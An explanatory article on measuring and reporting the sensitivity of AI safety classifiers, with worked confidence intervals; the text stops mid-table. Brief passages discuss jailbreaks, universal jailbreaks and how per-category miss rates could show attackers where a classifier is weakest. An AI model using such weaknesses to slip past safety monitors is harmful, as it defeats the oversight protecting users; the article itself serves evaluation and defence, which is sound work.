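# Reporting the sensitivity of AI safety classifiers: exact figures, confidence intervals and paired tests

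## What the sensitivity of a safety classifier measures

A safety classifier is a program that reads the text going into or coming out of an AI system and labels it harmful or not harmful. Engineers also call it a guardrail, a guard model or a safety filter. Most current safety classifiers are language models, usually much smaller than the chatbot whose text they check. They output only the label, sometimes with the name of the rule the text breaks.

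The sensitivity of a safety classifier is the share of harmful items that it flags. If testers give it 200 harmful messages and it flags 190, its observed sensitivity is 95%, and the other ten messages are misses. Sensitivity is also called "detection rate", "true-positive rate" or, usually in machine-learning papers, "recall".

### Where the classifiers sit

An input filter screens the user's prompt before the main model answers it. An output filter screens the answer, since an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful reply (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*). Many products do both, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 also gives a code for one of 14 hazard categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard judges each text against a written policy supplied by the developer instead of using fixed categories.

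Some filters work in stages. In Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic built to stop people from extracting help with weapons of mass destruction, the first stage screens all traffic by checking the main model's internal activity, which takes very little compute. It sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together.

A conversation monitor assesses each message in the context of what came before it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one conversation into a later one. Crisis detectors flag users who may be in danger. Sword Health's MindGuard checks each user message in a mental-health chat for signs of self-harm or harm to others. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier triggers a banner with helplines.

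### The two-by-two table

To test any of these, someone has to decide which items really are harmful. That decision is the reference label. Human experts usually supply it, sometimes another model does, and either can be wrong. An item with a harmful reference label is a positive, and every other item is a negative. Setting the label against the classifier's verdict gives four counts:

| | Positive (label: harmful) | Negative (label: not harmful) |
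|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), a false alarm |
| **Not flagged** | False negative (FN), a miss | True negative (TN) |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positives that the classifier flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of negatives that it leaves alone.
- False-positive rate = FP / (TN + FP), which is one minus specificity.
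- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are correct. Machine-learning papers call it precision.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all verdicts that are correct.

People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value (precision), which has the same numerator. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that high precision does not imply that a guardrail detected most of the actual risks. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts. One of them, gpt-oss-safeguard, was right 81% of the time when it flagged a prompt, but it missed 75% of the harmful prompts.

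### How the share of harmful traffic changes the picture

A hypothetical classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens 100,000 messages, 2% of which are harmful.

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,900 | 980 | 2,880 |
| **Not flagged** | 100 | 97,020 | 97,120 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,880 flags, 1,900 are correct, a predictive value of 66%. About one flag in three is a false alarm, even though the classifier flags only one harmless message in a hundred, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1.

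Sensitivity does not depend on the share of messages that are harmful, which epidemiologists call the prevalence, because it is calculated from the harmful column alone. Predictive value changes with prevalence because it is calculated from the top row, which includes both harmful and harmless messages. For sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *q* and prevalence *p*, it equals *sp* / (*sp* + *q*(1 − *p*)).

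| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Predictive value | Accuracy of a classifier that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.7% | 95% | 99.1% | 45.3% |
| 10% | 95% | 91.3% | 90% |
| 2% | 95% | 66.0% | 98% |
| 1% | 95% | 49.0% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 95% | 4.5% | 99.95% |

The top and bottom rows use real prevalences. The top row is from the benchmark that Harsh and colleagues assembled, where 54.7% of prompts were harmful. The bottom row is from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warns that such estimates may change materially as its methods improve, but even a figure ten times higher would be only 0.5%. On the benchmark, 1 in 100 of the classifier's flags is wrong, but at a prevalence of 0.05% about 95 in 100 would be.

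*The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a 2026 paper on predicting violent reoffending, states this as a requirement. For at least half the flags to be correct at prevalence *p*, the share of positives flagged must be at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times the share of negatives flagged. At 1% prevalence the required ratio is 99. The invented classifier's ratio is 95, so slightly fewer than half its flags in the table are correct. At 0.05% prevalence the required ratio is 1,999, so a classifier with 95% sensitivity could flag no more than about one harmless message in 2,100. Anthropic reports a rate close to that for Constitutional Classifiers++, which refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of live traffic.

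The last column of the table shows why accuracy is misleading. At 2% prevalence, a classifier that never flags anything is 98% accurate. One that catches a fifth of the harmful messages and raises no false alarms is 98.4% accurate, and the invented classifier, which catches nearly all of them, is 98.9% accurate. The last two differ by only half a percentage point, even though one misses 1,600 harmful messages and the other misses 100.

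Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, partly fixes this, since a classifier that never flags anything scores only 50%. But it still doesn't show the workload. The invented classifier has a balanced accuracy of 97% in every row, including the one where almost all its flags are wrong. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, a 2026 paper on software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, makes the same criticism about medical image tests.

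### Sensitivity at one threshold

Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, which raises sensitivity if any of them fall on harmful items and lowers specificity if any fall on harmless ones. A developer can reach 100% sensitivity on any test set by flagging everything.

*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how false alarms increase with sensitivity. Psychologists labelled 1,134 user messages from simulated therapy chats and marked 3.7% of them, about 42, as risky. The larger MindGuard model flagged 3.1% of the safe messages when its threshold was set to catch 90% of the risky ones, and 5.4% when it was set to catch 95%. Catching two more risky messages therefore meant roughly 25 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens after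 a flag. Showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it does little harm, but interrupting a therapeutic conversation does more.

In a staged system, the first threshold can be very low because a flag there only sends the exchange to a better classifier. But exchanges that the first stage does not flag never reach the later stages, so the sensitivity of the whole system cannot exceed that of its first stage.

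Sometimes the threshold is a rule about which labels count as a flag. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or "controversial". Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as a flag and found a sensitivity of 83.97%, the highest of their 14 models. Counting it as safe gives 46.75%, which would put the model tenth. The developers offer both options as official settings, called Strict Mode and Loose Mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) bases its average score on whichever mode did better on each benchmark. Users can't do the same on live traffic, because they can't know in advance which mode will do better.

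Software can also give the wrong error rate for a threshold without warning. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) recounted results for 21 classifiers that judge text by its similarity to known examples. The public code had estimated their error rates by interpolating linearly between neighbouring thresholds when the one it needed was missing. For one classifier, this gave a false-positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, whereas counting the flags gave 1.5% (23 out of 1,500).

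### One set of positives

A classifier has no single sensitivity to "harmful text", because some harmful text is much easier to spot. The 83.97% for Qwen3Guard pools four public collections:

| Collection | Positives | Sensitivity of Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 103 | 100% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 54.55% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | about 80% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 94.8% |

RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the positives, so the pooled sensitivity mostly reflects how the model does on that collection. Without that collection, the same model's pooled sensitivity rises to about 94%. Because sensitivity depends on the mix of positives, the constant 95% in the prevalence table holds only while the kind of harm stays the same. If harmful messages become more common because many milder ones are added, sensitivity may well change too.

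A percentage reported for a classifier may not refer to a set of positives at all. Anthropic says that its first Constitutional Classifiers blocked 95% of attacks that might otherwise have got past Claude's safety training. That figure comes from a fall in the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It measures how much protection the classifiers added to one model, so it isn't comparable to a sensitivity of 95% on labelled prompts.

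### One definition of harm

A classifier's measured sensitivity depends on how the reference labels define harm. RealToxicityPrompts comes with toxicity scores between 0 and 1 from an automated tool, and Harsh and colleagues labelled a prompt harmful if its score exceeded 0.5. When they lowered the cut-off to 0.3, Qwen3Guard's sensitivity across the whole benchmark was 71.2%, and when they raised it to 0.7, the sensitivity was 92.3%, although the model's verdicts were identical. A higher cut-off leaves fewer, more blatant positives, which are easier to catch. Precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8% as the share of prompts labelled harmful dropped from 90.6% to 24.4%.

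Crisis classifiers can differ substantially in what they count as a positive. Farinhas and colleagues count messages that signal imminent risk to the user or to others, and treat an account of past trauma or a remark about "drowning in work" as safe. According to Anthropic, the classifier on Claude.ai also flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide. Flagging a novelist's draft scene about suicide could therefore be correct under Anthropic's definition but a false alarm under that of Farinhas and colleagues.

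Sensitivity also depends on whether it is calculated by message or by conversation. In the MindGuard test set, 3.7% of messages are risky, but 25.4% of conversations contain at least one risky message. If a detector catches one of three risky messages in a conversation, its sensitivity for that conversation is 33% by message and 100% by conversation.

A report that gives a sensitivity therefore also has to give the threshold, the positives and the definition, so that a reader can check the figure. For Qwen3Guard that could read: "flagged 83.97% of 43,393 harmful English prompts from four public collections, counting 'controversial' as a flag, with the toxicity cut-off for RealToxicityPrompts at 0.5". Medicine has long followed much the same practice. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends that manufacturers state the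 condition of interest, the reference standard, the population the test is for and the population they studied.

### A test set is a sample

Even with all of that fixed, the observed sensitivity is an estimate. Suppose a classifier would flag exactly 95% of all the harmful messages its users will ever send. Nobody can collect and label all of those, so testers draw 100 at random. The same classifier might flag 97 of them but only 92 of another 100, purely by chance. Chance matters a great deal when a test set has few positives. In the MindGuard test set, flagging one more or one fewer harmful message changes the sensitivity by over two percentage points.

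NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes between how well a system did on particular test items and how well it would do on the wider universe of similar items. A single percentage tends to blur the two. Performance on the test items can be found by counting. Buyers and regulators nearly always care about performance on the wider universe, but any estimate of it is uncertain. A confidence interval can express that uncertainty as a range.

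All of this assumes that the sample resembles the traffic. According to the FDA guidance, enlarging a study does not reduce bias, but choosing the right subjects may. Safety test sets are often unrepresentative on purpose. OpenAI picks conversations for its mental-health tests because they are likely to draw a bad response from the model, and it says that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. A sensitivity measured on conversations chosen that way could be well below the figure for ordinary use, and adding ten thousand more of them would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

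## Giving the exact figure, and what a rounded bound hides

A report of sensitivity should give the number of positives the classifier caught, the number it was tested on, and the percentage, as in "flagged 190 of 200 harmful messages (95%)". The percentage alone is not enough, because 95% could mean 19 out of 20 or 1,900 out of 2,000. The 95% Wilson interval (a confidence interval that stays reliable for percentages near 100%) runs from 76.4% to 99.1% for 19 out of 20, and from 94.0% to 95.9% for 1,900 out of 2,000. A reader who has both counts can calculate the interval and check the percentage.

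Some reports state only that sensitivity was "below 95%" or "over 99%". These rounded bounds place the result on one side of a round number without giving the result itself.

### What "below 95%" can mean

Reporting a classifier's sensitivity only as "below 95%" hides how far below 95% it is. Anthropic measured a sensitivity of 94.8% for a classifier that detects questions about nuclear weapons. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) ran two general-purpose filters on 900 simulated messages from people in a mental-health crisis and measured sensitivities of 75.9% for NVIDIA's and 41.9% for OpenAI's.

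| Classifier | Sensitivity | Misses per 1,000 harmful items |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's nuclear classifier | 94.8% | 52 |
| NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail | 75.9% | 241 |
| OpenAI's Omni moderation model | 41.9% | 581 |

The test sets differ, so the table does not rank the classifiers. But an operator who expects 1,000 harmful messages a month would plan very differently for 52 misses than for 581.

A rounded bound also rules out most further calculation. If a test has 900 positives, "below 95%" means the classifier caught anywhere from 0 to 854 of them, and each of those results has a different confidence interval. If two classifiers are both reported only as "below 95%", readers can't test whether they differ.

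Rounded bounds also prevent readers from pooling results. Suppose a classifier catches 188 of 200 positives (94%) in one team's test and 45 of 60 (75%) in another's. Its pooled sensitivity is 233 out of 260, or 89.6%. Readers could not calculate this if both teams had reported only "below 95%". The two percentages without the counts would not be enough either, since their plain average is 84.5%.

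Bounds are just as bad for tracking a classifier over time. If its sensitivity drops from 94% to 60% after an update, it is reported as "below 95%" both times. A rise from 94.9% to 95.1% can look important because it crosses the bound, although the classifier catches only two more of every thousand harmful messages.

Rounding to a whole percentage loses information in the same way, though much less of it. Barnett (2018), in *Missing the point*, cites a review of research funding which reported that, in a study of 41,727 applications, 20% of applicants were women. The number of women could have been anything from 8,137 to 8,554. He also found an abstract that compared "263 [3%] of 8313" with "158 [2%] of 8261". Those percentages are too coarse to show the size of the difference, but Barnett could use the counts to recalculate them as 3.2% and 1.9%.

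### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a nuclear classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The classifier is meant to flag worrying conversations about nuclear weapons without flagging those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

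The NNSA couldn't share its classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations with the NNSA. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude, then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and generated hundreds of synthetic prompts to test it, some concerning and some benign. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the expected labels, Anthropic refined the system, and they repeated the process.

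Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and that 96.2% of its labels were correct. The text gives no counts and describes the test only as "hundreds" of prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts, while CDO Magazine reports 300, presenting a lower bound as an exact figure.

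Journalists also misread the percentages. TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* presents the 96% accuracy as the rate at which the classifier spots dangerous prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) originally described the remaining 5.2% as harmless conversations the classifier had flagged, and later corrected this to harmful conversations it had missed. A two-by-two table of counts would have made both mistakes less likely.

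Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the shorter of its two announcements, gives the classifier's performance only as "96% accuracy". Readers cannot calculate the sensitivity from that figure alone. If there were no false alarms, 96% accuracy would mean a sensitivity of 92% in a test where half the prompts were harmful, and 60% in a test where a tenth were.

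Anthropic has not published the counts, but the longer account gives enough to estimate them. With no false alarms, the 3.8% of prompts that were labeled wrongly were all misses. Misses made up 5.2% of the positives, so the positives were about 3.8/5.2, or 73%, of all prompts. Allowing for rounding in the published percentages, the share could be between 71% and 75%.

The number of misses also has to be a whole number, which narrows things down further.

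| Misses | Positives that would give 94.8% | Prompts that would give 96.2% | More than 300 prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 210–213 | 286–293 | No |
| 12 | 229–233 | 312–320 | Yes |
| 13 | 248–252 | 338–346 | Yes |
| 14 | 267–271 | 364–373 | Yes |
| 15 | 286–291 | 390–400 | Yes |

The smallest test that fits FedScoop's "more than 300" prompts has 12 misses. A typical case would be 220 caught out of 232 harmful prompts, with about 85 harmless ones. The Wilson interval for 220 out of 232 runs from 91.2% to 97.0%. With 15 misses out of 288, it would run from 91.6% to 96.8%, so the exact counts matter little. The weakest assumption is that the published percentages come from a single test of all 300-odd prompts. Anthropic went through several rounds, and if the last one used fewer prompts, the interval would be wider.

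A sensitivity of 94.8% can be reported as "below 95%" or rounded to 95%, and Anthropic describes it as "almost 95%" in the caption to its chart of the results. All three are correct, but readers would probably take away something different from each. The confidence interval extends well to both sides of 95%, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier's true sensitivity is above or below that figure. If the counts were 220 out of 232, one more detection would have raised the result to 95.3%, and "below 95%" would have become "over 95%".

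The count also matters for false alarms, because none in about 85 harmless prompts is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 4%. Anthropic took the absence of false alarms as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. In live traffic, however, it did flag some harmless conversations, including ones about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A later step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless.

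### Recovering the counts from a rounded figure

*Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* (Ihle, Wicks and colleagues, 2026) gives its figures to fewer digits than Anthropic did, yet a reader can recover every count. The chatbot, JUN, offers health and safety advice to pregnant women and mothers on probation, and has to recognise when a user is in crisis. The researchers tested it on 178 messages, 104 crisis and 74 non-crisis. For the crisis messages, they reported a recall (sensitivity) of 0.83 and a precision of 0.98.

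A recall of 0.83 means that JUN caught 86 of the 104 crisis messages (0.827) and missed 18, since catching 85 would give 0.82 and 87 would give 0.84. A precision of 0.98 means that it raised two false alarms (86 correct flags out of 88, or 0.977), since one would give 0.99 and three would give 0.97. It therefore correctly left 72 of the 74 other messages unflagged. The other figures in the table agree with these counts, including the overall accuracy of 0.89 (158 out of 178).

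Ihle and colleagues left out the confidence interval, but anyone can calculate it from the recovered counts. For 86 out of 104, it is 74.3% to 88.8%. Readers can also use the counts to avoid misreading the abstract, which gives only "89% accuracy" in detecting a crisis. Someone who took that for the sensitivity would expect about 11 misses among the 104 crisis messages, but there were 18.

This works because the report includes the number of positives. As a rule, a rounded percentage matches only one count if each item changes the percentage by at least one unit in the last printed digit. A whole percentage is enough for up to 100 positives, one decimal place for up to 1,000 and two for up to 10,000. JUN's 104 positives are slightly over the limit for whole percentages, but only one count happens to fit. If Anthropic had printed the number of positives in its nuclear test, readers could have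 worked out the number caught from "94.8%", provided there were no more than 1,000 positives.

### How many decimals to give

Rounding matters most when sensitivity is near 100%, because a small change there is a large relative change in the number of misses. For example, an increase from 99.0% to 99.5% halves the misses.

| Sensitivity | Misses per 10,000 positives | As a whole percentage | To one decimal place |
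|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 100 | 99% | 99.0% |
| 99.5% | 50 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 99.96% | 4 | 100% | 100.0% |

Someone who calculated the improvement from the whole percentages in the top two rows would conclude that all the misses had disappeared. Even rounded to one decimal place, 99.96% becomes 100.0%, although a classifier with 99.96% sensitivity would miss 400 out of a million harmful messages.

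The rounding rules for medical journals in *Too many digits* (Cole, 2015) recommend whole numbers for most percentages and allow one decimal place below 10%. Values over 90% may also need a decimal place if their complement is informative. The complement of sensitivity is the miss rate, which is usually what the reader most needs to know, so a sensitivity over 90% should normally have a decimal place. Barnett restates the rule using the sensitivity of a test, which he gives as 99.9% rather than 100%.

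When sensitivity is very high, the miss rate is a useful guide to how many digits to report. A miss rate of 0.04% needs both decimal places, so a sensitivity of 99.96% does too. A small test cannot support many digits. Each of JUN's 104 crisis messages accounts for almost one percentage point, so "83%" is precise enough and "82.69%" is excessive. Among 232 positives, each accounts for 0.43 points, which justifies "94.8%" but not "94.83%". Cole points out that the choice matters less when the counts appear beside the percentage, since readers can then calculate the exact value. He also advises keeping full precision during the calculations and rounding only at the end.

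A report should print 100% only if the classifier missed nothing, and it should still give the count. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), a paper on computer-generated chest X-rays, does this in its table of detectors, which shows "1,000 (99.6–100.0)" where a detector rejected all 1,000 generated images. The range in brackets is the Wilson interval, which shows that a detector with a perfect score on 1,000 images could still miss about four in every thousand.

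### "Over 99%" and "up to"

Bounds that make a classifier look good hide as much as those that make it look bad. "Over 99%" covers both 99.1%, which is nine misses per thousand, and 99.9%, which is one miss per thousand. A developer could also accurately describe its own 95.1% as "over 95%" and a competitor's 94.9% as "below 95%".

"Up to" is worse, because it usually gives the best of several results. Nelson and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation model caught between 9.7% and 91.6% of messages, depending on the kind of crisis. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the model catches "up to 91.6%" of crisis messages, even though it missed 58.1% of them overall. The paper's abstract gives the 9.7% as "below 0.10", which is close to the exact figure in the table, 0.097, but longer.

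### When a bound is appropriate

A one-sided confidence limit is a bound calculated from the data. For JUN's 86 out of 104, the 95% upper limit by Wilson's method is 87.9%, so we can say with 95% confidence that JUN's sensitivity to messages like those in the test is below 88%. This claim applies to messages outside the test, whereas "below 95%" as a description of an observed 94.8% applies only to the test result. The nuclear classifier's results do not support a claim that its true sensitivity is below 95%, because the confidence interval reaches 97.0%. A confidence limit still needs the counts next to it, so that others can check it or calculate a different one.

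A requirement is also a bound, but a round one loses no information. If a buyer decides before a test that a classifier must catch at least 95% of harmful messages, the figure is round because the buyer chose it. The report should still print the result beside the requirement, because "did not meet the 95% requirement" means only that the result was below 95%.

Finally, an author may have only a bound to report, such as FedScoop's "more than 300." The honest course is then to repeat it as a bound and name the source.

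Medical statisticians have also long argued over reporting p-values as bounds instead of exact figures. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, advice from a dental journal's statisticians, recommends printing "p = 0.24" instead of "p > 0.05". *The panacea statistical toolbox of a biomedical peer reviewer* (2015) describes a study with a sample of 20 and a p-value of 0.049. If the study were reported only as "P < 0.05", readers could not see how close the p-value was to 0.05, and few would think of repeating the study with a larger sample.

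Cole and the dental statisticians accept "p < 0.001" for very small p-values, but that exception does not apply to sensitivity. Hardly anyone would act differently on a p-value of 0.0005 than on one of 0.00005, but a classifier with 99.5% sensitivity misses ten times as many harmful messages as one with 99.95%.

Advice of this kind has had limited effect. *Statistical Reporting Quality in Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation Journals* (2026) found p-values printed as bounds such as "P < .05" in 214 of 433 articles. Lang and Altman wrote general guidelines for reporting basic statistics, *Statistical Analyses and Methods in the Published Literature* (SAMPL). Only 5% of the 141 members of the World Association of Medical Editors actively refer to them, according to Ordak's *Implementation of SAMPL guidelines* (2025).

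Firmer editorial policy may do more. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) found that the share of animal studies giving exact sample sizes rose from 46% to 69% in Nature journals after they changed their reporting policy, while in other journals it stayed at about 46% to 47%.

### False precision and help for attackers

One reasonable objection to exact figures is that "94.8%" looks more certain than a few hundred prompts can justify. When Barnett checked 43,119 percentages in the abstracts of medical and scientific papers, 33% had too many decimal places and only 12% had too few. Cole also objects mainly to excess precision. He cites a study that reported an odds ratio (a measure of how strongly a treatment and an outcome are linked) of 22.68, with a confidence interval from 7.51 to 73.67, and suggests "23 (8 to 70)" instead.

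But Cole's version is still a number with an interval, just without the digits that add no information. A count such as "86 of 104" has no false precision, and the interval beside it shows the uncertainty. A rounded bound is no more modest than the exact figure. Writing "below 95%" for 94.8% emphasizes which side of 95% the result fell on, and in the nuclear test that probably depended on a single prompt.

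The other objection, that exact figures could help people get past the classifier, is implausible for an overall sensitivity. Anthropic regards "universal jailbreaks", techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field, as the most worrying attacks on its safeguards. Someone looking for one would learn very little from knowing that a classifier missed 12 of 232 prompts, because they still wouldn't know which 12 it missed or why. They could already infer from "below 95%" that some prompts get through.

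The objection is much stronger for detailed breakdowns. The lowest figure that Nelson and colleagues found for OpenAI's model, 9.7%, was for messages about neglect. Because the test was about mental-health crises, developers can use that figure to see where to improve, and it doesn't help an attacker. A similar figure for one step in building a bomb would show an attacker where to try first. A developer facing that risk can withhold the breakdown and the missed prompts, state that it has done so, and show them to an evaluator with the right clearance. Anthropic did share its nuclear test results with the NNSA, and it published the overall 94.8%. Adding the number of harmful prompts would have given an attacker nothing useful, and readers would not have had to reconstruct it.

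## A confidence interval for one sensitivity, and a verdict against a required level

For a classifier that caught 380 of 400 harmful messages, the 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity is 92.4% to 96.7%. There are several other formulas, but the best-known one is unreliable near 100%, where most developers hope their results will be. The interval can also be used to judge whether a test has shown that a classifier meets a required level, shown that it falls short, or been inconclusive.

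### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the method, not any single interval. Suppose testers drew many sets of 400 harmful messages from the same traffic, ran the same classifier on each set and calculated an interval each time. About 95% of those intervals would contain the classifier's true sensitivity, but the tester can't tell whether any particular interval does.

Many people misread the interval as a 95% probability that the true sensitivity lies between 92.4% and 96.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that this describes a Bayesian credible interval, which needs an extra assumption. On average, only about 83% of repeat tests of the same size would give a result inside the first interval, not 95%, because each repeat has its own sampling error.

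The interval allows only for the luck of the draw. Wrong labels and near-duplicate prompts cause errors that no formula in this section includes.

A method's coverage is the share of its confidence intervals that contain the true value. A method designed for 95% coverage can have much lower coverage in practice, and that is the main reason to prefer one formula to another.

### The textbook formula

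Most introductory textbooks teach the Wald interval. For an observed sensitivity *p* on *n* positives, it is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard error, which estimates how much the observed sensitivity would vary from one sample to the next. Machine-learning papers often call this interval "CLT-based", after the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. For 380 of 400, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/400) = 0.0109, and 1.96 times that is 0.0214, so the interval runs from 92.9% to 97.1%.

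Now suppose the classifier catches all 400. Then 1 − *p* is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The formula gives the same interval for a classifier that caught three out of three. In any test with at least 14 positives, the upper end goes above 100% if the classifier misses one, two or three. For 19 of 20, the Wald interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults when they calculated intervals for language models on a 20-question test of tool use.

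This happens because the formula estimates the spread from the observed sensitivity. A classifier that happens to miss nothing gets an estimated spread of zero, so the interval is narrowest when luck has raised the observed sensitivity the most. Bootstrapping, which estimates the spread by resampling the test items, doesn't help with a perfect score, because resampling 400 hits always gives 400 hits.

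### Wilson's interval, step by step

Wilson's method, published in 1927, works out the spread from each possible true sensitivity instead. It keeps every value *θ* for which the observed result would not be surprising, meaning that the distance between *p* and *θ* is at most 1.96 × √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *θ*, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With *k* caught out of *n*, and *z* = 1.96, they are

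(*k* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± *z*/(*n* + *z*²) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4).

For 380 of 400:

1. *z*² is 3.84, so the denominator is 400 + 3.84 = 403.84.
2. Half of 3.84 is 1.92. The centre of the interval is (380 + 1.92)/403.84 = 94.57%.
3. Under the square root, 380 × 20/400 = 19. Adding a quarter of 3.84 gives 19.96, and its square root is 4.468.
4. Multiplying by 1.96 and dividing by 403.84 gives 0.0217, or 2.17 percentage points.
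5. The interval is 94.57% ± 2.17 points, which is 92.4% to 96.7%.

Both ends of the interval fit the definition. If the true sensitivity were 92.4%, 1.96 standard errors would be 2.6 points, which is the distance up to the observed 95.0%. If it were 96.7%, 1.96 standard errors would be 1.7 points, which is the distance down to 95.0%. The interval extends further below 95.0% than above it because results vary less when the true sensitivity is closer to 100%.

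The interval for the miss rate is 3.3% to 7.6%, which is the sensitivity interval subtracted from 100%, so it makes no difference whether a report counts hits or misses.

### Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval still uses a bell curve as an approximation, whereas the Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact probability of each number of misses. Its lower end is the true sensitivity at which a result this good or better would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the one at which a result this bad or worse would. Its coverage is never below 95%, whatever the true sensitivity and the number of positives. But because misses come in whole numbers, the coverage is usually above 95%, which makes the interval wider.

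A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, the plausibility assigned to each sensitivity before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, in which all values from 0% to 100% are equally plausible. After *k* hits in *n*, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The Jeffreys interval works the same way but adds one half to each count instead of one.

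| Method | 19 of 20 | 380 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 85.4–104.6% | 92.9–97.1% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 76.4–99.1% | 92.4–96.7% | 99.0–100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 75.1–99.9% | 92.4–96.9% | 99.1–100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 76.2–98.8% | 92.4–96.7% | 99.1–100% |
| Jeffreys | 78.9–99.5% | 92.5–96.8% | 99.4–100% |

With 400 positives, every method except Wald's gives nearly the same answer. The choice matters more with 20.

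A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that readers usually want. With a uniform prior, 380 hits in 400 make it about 45% probable that the true sensitivity is at least 95%. That probability is slightly below half because the prior pulls the estimate down. However, someone has to choose the prior. A uniform prior implies even odds, before the test, that the classifier misses more than half of harmful messages, which few people would believe of a commercial product. A more optimistic prior would narrow the interval, but a buyer has no reason to accept the seller's optimism. Bowyer and colleagues avoid informative priors for much the same reason, since the choice can be arbitrary and can bias the result.

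### How often each method is right

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of these methods for many combinations of sample size and true proportion. They found that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic even in large samples. When the true proportion is 0.5%, its coverage rises to 94.5% as the sample grows to 591, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It rises again to 94.8% by 953, then drops to 85.2% at 954.

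The same figures apply to a classifier with a true sensitivity of 99.5%. With one miss among 591 positives, the Wald interval just includes 99.5%, but with one miss among 592 it just excludes it. About 15% of tests of that size have exactly one miss, so adding a single positive lowers the interval's coverage by about 15 percentage points.

Brown and colleagues collected rules of thumb for avoiding such failures from 11 popular textbooks. A common one allows the Wald interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five. They showed that coverage can be as low as 87.5% even in very large samples that meet this condition. They also objected that nobody can check the condition, because it depends on the true proportion.

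Bowyer and colleagues studied the question by simulation, with language-model tests in mind. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of test results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their nominal coverage, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to it at every size.

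The 92.5% understates the problem for safety classifiers, because it is an average over true rates from 0% to 100%, and the Wald interval does worst at the extremes. The exact coverage with 100 positives can be calculated for particular sensitivities:

| True sensitivity | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
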